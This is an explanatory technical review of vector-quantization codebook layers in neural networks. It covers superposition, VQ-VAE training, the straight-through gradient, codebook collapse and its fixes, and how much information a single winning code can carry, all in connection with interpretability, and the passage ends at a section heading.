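# Vector quantization and codebook bottlenecks: does letting a single code win make neural networks interpretable?

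## Competition between units, from many winners to one

Vector quantization compresses data by replacing each vector (a list of numbers) with the nearest vector in a finite list called the codebook. Each vector in the codebook is a code. The method comes from signal processing, and researchers later built it into neural networks. A codebook layer replaces the output of the layer below with the closest code, or with the sum of the k closest codes, where k is a small number that the designer picks. When k = 1, a single code wins and the layer outputs only that code.

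Much of the recent interest concerns interpretability, the effort to work out what a network is computing from its internal numbers. Unlike a layer that outputs a thousand continuous numbers, a layer that can only output one of ten thousand codes has entries to look up. A researcher can collect the inputs that select each code and see what they have in common, though this is only useful if each code has one meaning. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put such layers inside language models for this reason in *Codebook Features*, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) describes a nearest-code codebook for a language model whose own weights stay frozen.

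### Features, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each position in the input, such as a word or an image patch, a layer produces an activation vector with one number per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the month of the year. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that features are hard to define satisfactorily, but they generally treat them as directions in the space of activation vectors. An input with several features then produces the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

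*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares coding schemes using coloured shapes, an example taken from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose that every object is red or blue, and a circle or a square. A network with four neurons can give one to each feature. A red circle then switches on the red neuron and the circle neuron, and you can tell whether an object is red by looking at the red neuron alone. Such a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one feature.

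With one neuron removed, red could be the direction (1, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0), circle (0, 0, 1) and square (1, 1, 0). A red circle then gives (1, 0, 1) and a blue square gives (1, 2, 0). The first neuron is 1 in both cases, because of the colour in the first and the shape in the second, so it is polysemantic. The three values together still distinguish all four combinations of colour and shape, but the neurons can no longer be interpreted one at a time.

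In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The features then interfere with each other, so that if the directions for "square" and "red" overlap, every square also raises the number that stands for red. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that superposition depended on how rare the features were. When features were common, a network with room for two kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rare, they seldom appeared together, and the networks stored more of them. Some neurons in real networks look like the result of superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

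### How hard the units compete

Superposition needs several neurons to be active at once, in varying proportions. A competition rule restricts this by letting some units suppress the activity of others. Suppose the four neurons from the earlier example, with one feature each, receive a slightly blurred red circle, and their raw scores are 3 for red, 2 for circle, 1 for square and 0 for blue.

| Rule | Red | Circle | Square | Blue |
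|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single winner, set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without competition, each unit outputs its own score regardless of the others. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the outputs sum to 1. An increase in one unit's output therefore lowers the rest, though none ever reaches exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" first controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises red's share from 0.64 to 0.86, and the share approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Mozer's *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* treats winner-take-all competition as this limiting case. Top-k keeps the k highest scores and sets the others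 to zero.

The bottom row of the table no longer includes the shape. Sharper scoring would not recover it, because a unit that represents "red" cannot also represent "circle". If only one unit can be active and the network has to encode both color and shape, its units must represent whole objects, such as "red circle".

### Local and distributed codes

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, call a representation local when it uses one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, places the two on a scale by the share of units active at any moment. A keyboard uses a local code for letters, with one key for each. A computer's binary code for the same letters is dense, with about half the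 units active. Sparse codes, with a small share of units active, fall between the two.

A single-winner rule produces a local code, which needs an entry for every combination of features. The toy world needs four entries, for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. One unit per feature would also take four, but only because the world is so small. With ten colours and ten shapes, a single winner needs 100 codes, while two winners need 20 because every red shape shares the code for "red". With ten sizes as well, a single winner needs 1,000 codes and three winners need 30.

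Mozer shows how a network can learn the reusable kind of code while keeping strict competition. In his example, four data points sit at the corners of a rectangle. Left and right stand for the two colours, and top and bottom for the two shapes. A pool of two competing units learns to separate left from right, which is the larger difference. The network then subtracts the winner's vector from the input, which leaves only the vertical difference, and a second pool of two units learns that. Together, the winners from the two pools identify the corner. Mozer needs the subtraction because pools that learn independently often learn the same split.

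The single-winner rule comes from competitive learning. David Rumelhart and David Zipser studied a simple version in a 1985 article. In each group of units, the one with the largest input goes to 1 and the others go to 0. Only the winner learns, by shifting its weights towards the current input pattern. When Rumelhart and Zipser showed such a network the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, a group of two units sorted the pairs by the letter in one position, while a group of four gave each pair its own unit.

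Földiák notes that local codes are simple but do not generalize between items. Learning about red circles does not disturb what the system knows about red squares, but it does not help either. A codebook layer can partly avoid this limitation. Its choice of code is local, but each code is a vector spread over many neurons, and the vectors for red circle and red square can lie close together, so that later layers treat them alike. Olah points out that in a local code, a weighted sum over the units for red things could detect redness even though no single unit represents red. Someone who inspects such a network one code at a time will therefore find codes for coloured shapes but none for the colours themselves.

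### Latents with a strength, codes without one

The main rival to the codebook as a tool for reading networks is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that researchers usually train on the activation vectors of a finished one. It rebuilds each activation vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each hidden unit, or latent, has a fixed direction d and a strength f that varies with the input and is never negative; b is a constant offset. There are usually far more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the latents. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. In the three-neuron example, the vector (1, 2, 0) can be written exactly as one part blue plus one part square, or as one part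 red plus two parts blue. The penalty is smaller for blue plus square because its total strength is 2 rather than 3. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that latents scored higher than directions from other methods on an automated measure of interpretability.

A top-1 sparse autoencoder also has a single winner, but it differs from vector quantization because the winning latent keeps its strength. A dull red circle and a vivid one might produce the same direction at strengths 0.4 and 0.9. A codebook with k = 1 has to output the same vector for both or use a separate code for each. Tamkin and colleagues call these two views features-as-directions and features-as-points.

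The strength matters because it can carry information of its own. In a small construction by Tamkin and colleagues, x is the strength along one direction, and a softmax takes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 as inputs. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. Later layers could therefore extract three different features from a single latent, with no other latent active. A network could also pass information through activations so faint that a researcher would dismiss them as noise. A code is either selected or absent, so it cannot carry information in either of these ways. But many real properties, such as how positive a review is, come in degrees, and a codebook can only express degrees by using several codes.

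### The argument for one meaning per code

The argument that codes should be readable, with each one meaning one thing, has two premises. First, only one code is active, so no other code can interfere with it. Second, the codebook can have more codes than there are neurons, so features need not share codes for lack of room, the way they have to share neurons.

The premise about interference is true by construction, but only within one codebook and at one position. Tamkin and colleagues gave a separate codebook to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, so even their k = 1 models had several codes active per layer. They also suspect that their networks store some information at neighbouring words and fetch it later. Meaning could therefore still be spread across codes in different codebooks or at different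 positions.

A codebook can have many more codes than its layer has neurons. One model in *Codebook Features* had codebooks of 10,000 codes for layers 128 neurons wide. But comparing these numbers overstates the codebook's capacity. If a single winning code must carry all the information the later layers need, the codebook has to cover the combinations of features, and the number of combinations multiplies as features are added.

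The weakest step in the argument for a single winner is the inference that features will stop sharing neurons once they no longer need to. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They attribute this to the way language models are trained.

Tamkin and colleagues name two ways the argument can fail. One is that a single code can represent several features, as when the same code wins for red circles and for blue squares. They acknowledge cases of this in their own models. Rumelhart and Zipser had already met a version of the problem when they trained competing units on straight lines in a six-by-six grid, hoping the units would separate horizontal lines from vertical ones. Typically, each of two units ended up winning for three horizontal and three vertical lines, because two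 horizontal lines share no grid points, while each crosses every vertical line. The units had grouped the lines correctly by overlap, but overlap did not match the distinction the researchers wanted. A codebook also groups inputs by closeness, so it runs the same risk.

The other failure is that one feature can be spread over several codes. When more than one code is active, a feature might be represented only by a combination. For example, codes 1 and 2 together could mean happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together could mean cars, while code 1 has no particular meaning by itself. When only one code is active, a feature is more likely to be split, with "red" spread over the codes for red circles, red squares and so on. A larger codebook should reduce mixing, but it leaves more room for splitting.

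### Three tests of meaning

Precision is the share of a code's activations that fall on the feature it is supposed to represent. If a code wins on 50 inputs and 45 of them are red, its precision for red is 90%. Purity is a similar measure for data sorted into classes, and measures how far a code is confined to one class. Low values of either show that a code mixes features, but neither measure detects a feature that is split across several codes. A code that wins only on red circles has perfect precision for red, even if it misses every red square. The missed squares lower its recall, which is the share of all red inputs on which the code wins.

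Both measures need labels, which don't exist for most of what a language model represents. Without labels, a person or another language model can read a sample of the inputs on which a code wins and describe what they have in common, or rate how well a proposed description fits. This works for features that nobody thought of in advance, but it is an easier test to pass because a vague enough description will cover a mixture of features.

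Causal tests change the code and measure the effect on the output. If a code means "red circle", replacing it with the code for "blue circle" should make the rest of the network behave as though the object were blue. Tamkin and colleagues make swaps of this kind, and they also force codes on while a model writes, to steer its topic. Unlike precision or judgement, an intervention can show that a code has no effect on the output even when the inputs that activate it form a tidy set.

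Word-by-word and passage-level tests of a code can disagree. Tamkin and colleagues describe a code for fighting, in a model trained on children's stories, that may be active on the word "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". A word-by-word test would count this as a false alarm and a miss, while a passage-level test would count it as a hit.

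## How a codebook layer selects its code and how it is trained

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, requires calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Choosing the nearest code breaks this calculation, because after a slight change in the layer's input, the same code is usually still the nearest and the layer's output stays the same. Much of a codebook layer's design is meant to work around this problem.

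### The VQ-VAE

Most current codebook layers descend from the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a VQ-VAE, an encoder turns the input x into a vector z. The codebook layer measures the distance from z to every code and replaces z with the nearest code, e. The decoder receives only e and is trained to reconstruct x from it.

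In practice the encoder produces many vectors for each input. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues turned images of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions and, separately for each position, chose one code from a shared codebook of 512. Each image was therefore represented by 1,024 codes. This took about 43 times fewer bits than the original pixels, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier.

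"Variational" in the name refers to a family of autoencoders whose encoder outputs a probability distribution. Their loss has a term that keeps this distribution close to a fixed one. In the VQ-VAE, the encoder gives the nearest code a probability of 1, and the fixed distribution treats all K codes as equally likely. The extra term then always equals log K, so it doesn't affect training. On a standard set of small images, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per dimension to describe the data, against 4.51 for a variational autoencoder with continuous values, so the loss in performance from using codes was fairly small there.

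### Copying the gradient past the lookup

When z moves within its cell, the region of space in which one code is nearest, the layer's output stays the same, so its slope is zero. When z crosses into another cell, the output jumps, so it has no slope at the boundary. The slope therefore doesn't show which way the encoder should move z.

Van den Oord and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which runs the lookup normally in the forward direction and ignores it in the backward direction. The gradient at the decoder's input, which gives the effect of small changes in e on the error, goes unchanged to the encoder's output, as if z and e were the same vector. In code, this takes one line:

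output = z + sg(e − z)

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged, but training treats that value as a constant. The output therefore equals e, and its slope with respect to z is 1.

The copied gradient is an approximation, and it gets worse as z gets further from its code. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the copied gradient by the distance from z to the code, multiplied by a number that measures how sharply the loss curves there. A badly placed codebook therefore also gives the encoder inaccurate gradients. The copied gradient is also the same for every point in a cell, whether the point is next to the code or at the edge.

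More accurate gradients do not necessarily help. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) tried correcting the gradient for the curvature of the loss, and also computing it exactly with a second pass that skipped the codebook. Both methods performed poorly. The researchers suspect that the encoder was training as part of an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder was training on codes. Van den Oord and colleagues had earlier tried replacing the hard choice with a weighted mixture of codes that gradually narrowed to a single code. The decoder always learned to undo the mixing, so no real quantization took place.

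### The three parts of the loss

The straight-through estimator trains the encoder but leaves the codes where they are, because the copied gradient bypasses them. The VQ-VAE therefore adds two terms to the reconstruction error. With x̂ for the rebuilt input, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, which trains the decoder directly and the encoder through the copied gradient. The second, the codebook term, moves the winning code towards the encoder's output z, which a stop-gradient holds fixed. The third, the commitment term, holds the code fixed and moves the encoder's output towards it. Without this term, the encoder's outputs could keep growing and the codes might never catch up. The constant β sets the commitment term's strength. Van den Oord and colleagues used 0.25 and found that results varied little for values from 0.1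 to 2.0.

The table shows one update with three two-dimensional codes and an encoder output of z = (3, 1).

| Code | Vector | Squared distance from z | Cosine similarity with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 10 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, 0) | 2 | 0.95 |
| C | (0, 4) | 18 | 0.32 |

B is nearest, so the decoder receives (4, 0). Suppose the gradient of the reconstruction error at the decoder's input is (−2, −2), which means the error would fall if either number rose. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.1 and β is 0.25.

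Only the codebook term changes B. Its gradient is 2(B − z) = (2, −2), and a step in the opposite direction moves B to (3.8, 0.2). The encoder's output receives the copied gradient (−2, −2) plus the commitment gradient 2 × 0.25 × (z − B) = (−0.5, 0.5), for a total of (−2.5, −1.5). A step in the opposite direction moves z to (3.25, 1.15). (Strictly, the step changes the encoder's weights, which in turn moves z.) The squared distance between z and B falls from 2 to about 1.2, and A and C do not move.

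The reconstruction error pushes z up and to the right, towards A. If later updates keep pushing that way, z will eventually cross into A's cell, and the layer will select A instead. The encoder can therefore learn to choose a different code even though the choice itself has no gradient.

### Moving averages and k-means

There is another way to move the codes, which van den Oord and colleagues describe in an appendix but did not use in their own experiments. For each code, it keeps a running count N of the encoder outputs that chose the code and a running sum m of those outputs. After each batch of training examples,

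N ← 0.99 N + 0.01 × (number of outputs that chose the code)

m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 × (sum of those outputs)

and the code becomes m/N. This replaces the codebook term in the loss. If B starts with N = 1 and m = (4, 0), and z = (3, 1) is the only output in the batch that chooses it, then N stays at 1, m becomes (3.99, 0.01), and so does B.

K-means, a much older clustering method, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It would have moved B all the way to (3, 1). The moving average makes the same correction in small steps because each batch contains only a sample of the data. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) proves that updating only the winner is also, on average, gradient descent on the k-means error. If the encoder stays fixed and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, each code settles at the average of its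 cell, though another arrangement might have a lower error.

A code trained this way settles at the centre of the inputs assigned to it, whether or not those inputs share a meaning. They share one only if the encoder places related inputs near each other.

### A codebook layer inside a language model

Tamkin and colleagues changed several parts of this design to put codebooks inside language models. Their layer compares the activation vector a with each code c by cosine similarity,

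sim(a, c) = a · c / (|a| |c|)

which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The layer picks the k codes with the highest similarity, adds them up without weights, and outputs the sum in place of a.

The choice of measure can change the winner. In the table above, B is nearest to (3, 1), but A points in the same direction as (3, 1), so it wins on cosine similarity. With k = 1, the layer outputs (6, 2), which has the right direction but is twice as long as the input. With k = 2, it outputs A + B = (10, 2), which is much too long. For a sum of codes to match the input, the codes have to become shorter during training.

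The selection rule doesn't constrain the length of the codes, because cosine similarity ignores length. Tamkin and colleagues found that codes often grew during training and made it unstable, so they added a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the layer's output and its input. A stop-gradient on the input ensures that this loss updates only the codes. Without it, the loss would also pull the input towards the codes, like the commitment term of the VQ-VAE, and they found that preventing this was important to avoid damaging the language model. They also normalised the layer's input, which made training more stable and improved accuracy.

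The other part of the loss is the usual language-model error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a VQ-VAE, the main error doesn't train the codes, but here it does. In one test, Tamkin and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained only the codebooks on next-token prediction. The prediction error pushes codes to be useful to later layers as well as close to the activations they replace, so there is some reason to hope that they follow distinctions the model uses. A later section gives the results of the test, which were much worse than training everything together.

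A VQ-VAE puts its codebook at a bottleneck in the middle of the network, which everything must pass through. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks (small networks that process each position separately) read from this stream and add their results to it. Tamkin and colleagues put a separate codebook on the output of each attention head, each MLP block, or both, before that output joins the stream. Their larger model had 24 layers of 16 heads, so the version with codebooks on attention heads had 384 codebooks, with 10,000 codes each by default.

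This leaves the stream intact, which helps deep networks train, but it also means a codebook restricts only what one component adds, not all the information in the stream at that position. In the attention-only version, the MLP blocks still add ordinary continuous vectors to the stream, and the codes cannot account for the information in those vectors.

### Why codes die

In the worked example, A and C did not move because they did not win. The moving average also leaves a losing code in place, because N and m shrink by the same factor and m/N stays the same. A code that never wins is a dead code, and researchers call it codebook collapse when many codes are dead.

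Lu and colleagues blame changes in the encoder. All inputs share the encoder's weights, so an update for one input also shifts the outputs for the others. Suppose the encoder's outputs for some inputs start near C. As the network trains on other examples, those outputs drift, and some end up in B's cell. B then moves towards them. C has not moved, so it is now further from the data and even less likely to win. Larger batches should help, because more codes win in each step. Lu and colleagues found that reconstruction improved steadily with batch size, though they did not report code use in that test.

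The winning codes also become hard to displace. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* that encoder outputs move towards the selected codes while those codes move towards the outputs. The same small group of codes therefore keeps being selected, and the rest of the codebook goes unused.

Codes can also be dead from the start because they are too far from the data. Fang, Guo and colleagues scattered data points in one disc and codes in another of the same size, then moved the discs together. The share of codes in use rose from 2% when the discs were far apart to 100% when they coincided. When the discs shared a centre but the codes' disc was larger, use fell to as little as 45%, because the outer codes had no data near them. A smaller disc of codes kept almost all of them in use but left the outer data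 points further from any code.

Encoder drift cannot be the only cause of collapse, although Lu and colleagues call it the fundamental one. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a codebook for an image encoder with frozen weights. Ordinary vector quantization still used only 0.2% of its 65,536 codes, even though the encoder could not drift. Drift explains how a well-placed code can later stop being used. Lu and colleagues analyse this case, since they assume that the codes start at the k-means solution.

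Dead codes are not always a sign of failure. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small k = 1 transformer on sequences of digits and found that its first MLP codebook used only 11 of its 10,000 codes. The codes in use responded to individual digits, of which there are only ten. Codebooks in later layers used between 247 and 3,071 codes. Starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the extra codes may help during training even if they end up dead.

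Counting the codes in use can also hide a partial collapse, because a code that wins once counts as much as one that wins a million times. Fang, Guo and colleagues therefore also report perplexity, an effective number of codes calculated as e raised to the entropy of the codes' shares of wins. Four codes that win equally often have a perplexity of 4. If one of them wins 97% of the time and the other three win 1% each, usage is still 100% but perplexity is about 1.2. In a one-layer language model, Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes were active extremely often and many hardly ever, much like words in ordinary text. Some of the unevenness in code use may therefore come from the data.

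### Keeping codes in use

The simplest remedy is to start the codes near the data by running k-means on a sample of encoder outputs. *TRACE* (2026), a system for sending transformer activations between devices as code numbers, combines this with cosine similarity and recycling of dead codes. Tamkin and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from k-means initialisation in their language models. Lu and colleagues ask why anyone who has already run k-means should train the codebook with the network, when they could train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it and cluster its outputs. They suggest that using a codebook during training stops the autoencoder from merely learning to copy, but know of no study that has tested this.

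Restarts move dead codes back to the data during training. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 audio model that reset little-used codes to current encoder outputs. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets a code to an average of recent encoder outputs if its wins stay below a threshold over a window of 10 batches. This improved reconstruction for a VQ-VAE with one level of codes and for one with several.

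Another approach is stochastic selection, which sometimes selects a code other than the nearest. It either picks a code at random, with nearer codes more likely, or adds noise to the encoder's output and reduces the noise as training goes on. More codes get updated this way, but the benefit may not last once the randomness is gone. Zhu and colleagues note that the image generator DALL-E used most of its codes during training but only a small subset afterwards.

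Several newer methods directly move the codes that were not selected. SimVQ (Zhu et al.) fills a table with random codes, freezes it, and multiplies every code by one learned matrix W. An update for the selected code changes W, which moves all the codes together. In a two-dimensional test with ten codes and two targets, ordinary training moved only the two nearest codes, while training W moved all ten. With 65,536 codes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary training used 1.4% of the codebook, the moving average used 4.5%, and SimVQ used 100%. SimVQ also used 100% with 262,144 codes.

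Lu and colleagues object that one matrix cannot place each code freely, so SimVQ may not be able to reach the k-means solution. Their NS-VQ pulls every losing code towards the current encoder output, and pulls nearby codes harder. Their TransVQ replaces SimVQ's matrix with a small transformer block. They tested these three methods and the moving average on 30,000 photographs of faces, with 64-dimensional codes. With the largest codebook they tried, all four methods kept every code in use. Reconstruction FID, which compares the statistics of original and rebuilt images and is lower when they are more alike, was 13.7 for TransVQ, 14.0 for NS-VQ, 14.4 for SimVQ and 19.4 for the moving average.

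Fang, Guo and colleagues instead add a loss that measures how far the distribution of codes is from the distribution of encoder outputs. Its gradient updates only the codes. One version uses a Wasserstein distance that compares only the averages and spreads of the two distributions, while the other uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which makes no assumption about their shape.

The rotation trick of Fifty and colleagues changes the gradient that reaches the encoder. It treats the lookup as a rotation and stretch that turns z into its code, and applies the matching change to the gradient on the backward pass. In the worked example, turning (3, 1) into (4, 0) takes a clockwise rotation of about 18 degrees and a stretch of about 1.26, so the encoder would get (−1.6, −3.2) instead of the copied (−2, −2). Another point in B's cell would get a different gradient, so the update can push points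 in the same cell apart and move some of them to codes that were not winning. In one image model, this raised code use from 2% to 27% and cut reconstruction FID from 5.0 to 1.1.

Finite scalar quantization, from Mentzer and colleagues, has no learned codebook to collapse. It reduces the encoder's output to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to a whole number. With three numbers and three levels, (0.3, −1.2, 2.0) becomes (0, −1, 1), one of 27 possible codes. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that the method also needs no auxiliary losses. It still uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step. In an image generator with about a thousand codes, finite scalar quantization used all of them, while vector quantization used 81%, and the generated images were about equally good.

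Fang, Mou and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same frozen encoder, with 65,536 codes each. They measured the FID scores after retraining the decoder for each method. Online VQ revives little-used codes.

| Method | Codes in use | Squared error | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector quantization | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Online VQ | 13.5% | 0.280 | 1.38 |
| Moving average | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
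| Wasserstein matching | 99.6% | 0.201 | 0.92 |
| MMD matching | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| Finite scalar quantization | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |

Finite scalar quantization used every code but had a larger error than the moving average, which left a third of its codes unused. Across all the methods in the study, FID correlated almost perfectly with squared error (a rank correlation of 0.996) and much less strongly with code use (−0.54). Fang, Mou and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the smallest possible error must use all its codes, but using every code does not guarantee a good fit.

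The percentage of codes in use is hard to compare across papers because it depends on the encoder, the data, the size of the codebook and the way of counting, as well as on the training method. With the moving average, it was 4.5% in the ImageNet experiment of Zhu and colleagues, 65.5% in the frozen-encoder comparison and 100% on the face photographs. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) reports 41% of codes in use and 52% dead for the moving average on ImageNet, compared with 71% in use and 9% dead for its own method, GRIT-VQ. Neither pair adds up to 100%, so "dead" there can't simply mean "not in use".

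All of these comparisons measure how well images are rebuilt. Reviving a code divides the layer's space more finely, but someone would still have to check whether the new cell corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

### Several contests at once

A layer can select more than one code without giving up strict competition. Tamkin and colleagues' layer selects the k nearest codes from a single codebook. Layers with grouped or residual codebooks instead select one code from each of several codebooks.

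A layer with grouped codebooks, also called product quantization, splits the vector into chunks, each with its own codebook. The layer finds the nearest code for each chunk and joins these codes end to end. With two codebooks of 256 codes each, it can produce 65,536 outputs from 512 stored codes. Finite scalar quantization is an extreme case, with one number per chunk and fixed levels in place of learned codes.

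Grouping makes it easier to keep codes in use, since each list is short. In the frozen-encoder comparison, grouped codebooks trained by moving average used all 65,536 combinations, while a single codebook trained the same way used 65.5% of its codes. But a grouped codebook can only form combinations of its chunks, while a single codebook can put each code anywhere, so the best single codebook had a slightly lower error (0.201 against 0.209). Tamkin and colleagues used grouping for the MLP blocks of their larger model, whose outputs were hard to capture with a single codebook. They split each output into 16 chunks and found that training was more stable and accuracy 4–5% higher when the codes learned ten times faster than the rest of the model.

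Whether grouped codes are easier to interpret depends on where the vector is split. If colour occupied the first half of the vector and shape the second, each codebook could learn one of them. But nothing in particular makes a network arrange its features this way, and a feature whose direction has components in both halves would be split between the two codebooks.

Residual codebooks work in sequence on the whole vector. The first selects the code nearest to the input and subtracts it, the second selects the code nearest to the remainder, and so on. The output is the sum of the selected codes. For (3, 1), a first codebook with codes A, B and C would select B, leaving (−1, 1). If the second codebook contained (−1, 0.5), the sum would be (3, 0.5), much closer to the input than B alone. Mozer's two pools of competing units, which separated left from right and then top from bottom, worked the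 same way.

The order affects what the codes can mean. A code in the first codebook stands for a region of the activation space, as in an ordinary VQ-VAE, while a code in the second stands for a correction that can follow many different first codes. This works well in Mozer's rectangle because "top" means the same thing on the left as on the right. Where the leftovers from different cells have little in common, a code in the second codebook may be interpretable only together with the first code.

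## Theory: how much information one winner can carry

A codebook layer limits how much information reaches the rest of the network, because its output is always a choice from a list of codes. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two codes carries at most 1 bit, a choice among four at most 2 bits, and a choice among C codes at most log₂ C bits.

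With k winners from one codebook, the layer has as many possible outputs as there are ways to pick k different codes from C. Mathematicians write this number as "C choose k":

(C choose k) = C! / (k! (C − k)!)

The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. When a layer adds k winning codes together, the number of ordered choices is divided by k! because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. With M grouped codebooks of C codes each and one winner per codebook, there are C^M possible outputs, so the capacity is M log₂ C.

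Tamkin and colleagues calculated these limits for codebooks of 10,000 codes, rounding up to whole bits:

| Output of the layer | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

One winner from a codebook of 10,000 codes can carry 13.3 bits. Eight winners from the same codebook carry less than eight times that, because their order is lost. Eight grouped codebooks of that size, with one winner each, would carry the full 106 bits.

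The table makes the bottleneck look tighter than it was in some of their models. In the larger model, each attention head outputs only 64 numbers. At 4 bits each, those numbers would take 256 bits, compared with 91 for eight codes. With eight codes each, the 16 heads in a layer could together pass on 1,456 bits. These models lost much less accuracy than the drop in bits might suggest, as a later section shows.

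Splitting a codebook into groups increases its capacity without adding vectors. *UniDexTok* (2026), a system that turns robot hand poses into codes, has 256 learned vectors. In a single codebook, they would give 256 possible outputs, or 8 bits. *UniDexTok* instead divides them into eight groups of 32 and picks one vector from each, which gives 32⁸ combinations, about a trillion, or 40 bits.

### Upper limits and actual use

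A layer only reaches these limits if all its possible outputs are equally common. Otherwise, the average information in a selection is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which code i wins. In the earlier example of four codes, one of which wins 97% of the time, a selection carries only 0.24 bits on average instead of 2.

Tamkin and colleagues' one-layer language model used its codes unevenly, in a pattern resembling word frequencies. The second most common word is roughly half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. If 10,000 codes followed this rule exactly, one selection would carry about 9.5 bits instead of 13.3. Dead codes lower the figure further. In their model of digit sequences, the codebook that used only 11 of its 10,000 codes could carry at most 3.5 bits per selection. *LGQ* (2026), a paper on image codebooks, describes such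 underuse as an effective vocabulary far smaller than the nominal one.

Grouped codebooks can also lose capacity when their groups carry overlapping information. *dNaViT* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which describes a system for turning images into codes, points out that the groups all encode the same piece of image, so their codes are not necessarily independent. If one group's code helps predict another's, the two together carry less information than the sum of their separate entropies. Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness, since a codebook could use its bits on details that later layers ignore.

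### Why combinations are expensive

Suppose an input has n independent yes-or-no features and later layers need all of them. A distributed code can represent them with n units, one per feature. If only one code can win, the codebook needs a separate code for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, which means 1,024 codes for 10 features and 1,048,576 for 20. A codebook of 10,000 codes can cover every combination of 13 features but not of 14.

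The codes also have to be stored and trained. In a layer 1,024 numbers wide, the codebook for 20 features would contain about a billion numbers, more than twice as many as Tamkin and colleagues' entire larger language model. Each code would also need to win often enough during training to reach the right position.

2ⁿ codes are needed only in the worst case, where every combination of features needs its own code. If each of the 20 features is present on only 5% of inputs, most inputs have at most one of them. A codebook covering every combination of up to three features needs 1,351 codes and handles about 98% of inputs. A single winner can therefore represent rare features much more easily than common ones.

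But rarity only helps while few features are present at once. With 1,000 features, each present on 1% of inputs, an average input has ten. Identifying the combination takes about 81 bits, so a codebook with a single winner would need about 10²⁴ codes. A codebook of realistic size has to give the same code to many different combinations, which loses information about some features.

Letting the winner vary in strength doesn't fully solve this. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called a mixture of factor analysers on artificial data in which each point was a sum of several parts. Like a codebook with one winner, the model assumes that each point comes from one component, but it is more flexible because each component is a region with its own internal coordinates. It recovered only 38% of the variance of the individual parts. Keeping the learned regions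 but adding their contributions together raised the figure to 88%, which shows that the model had found most of the parts but could not represent several of them at once.

### Quantizers that cooperate

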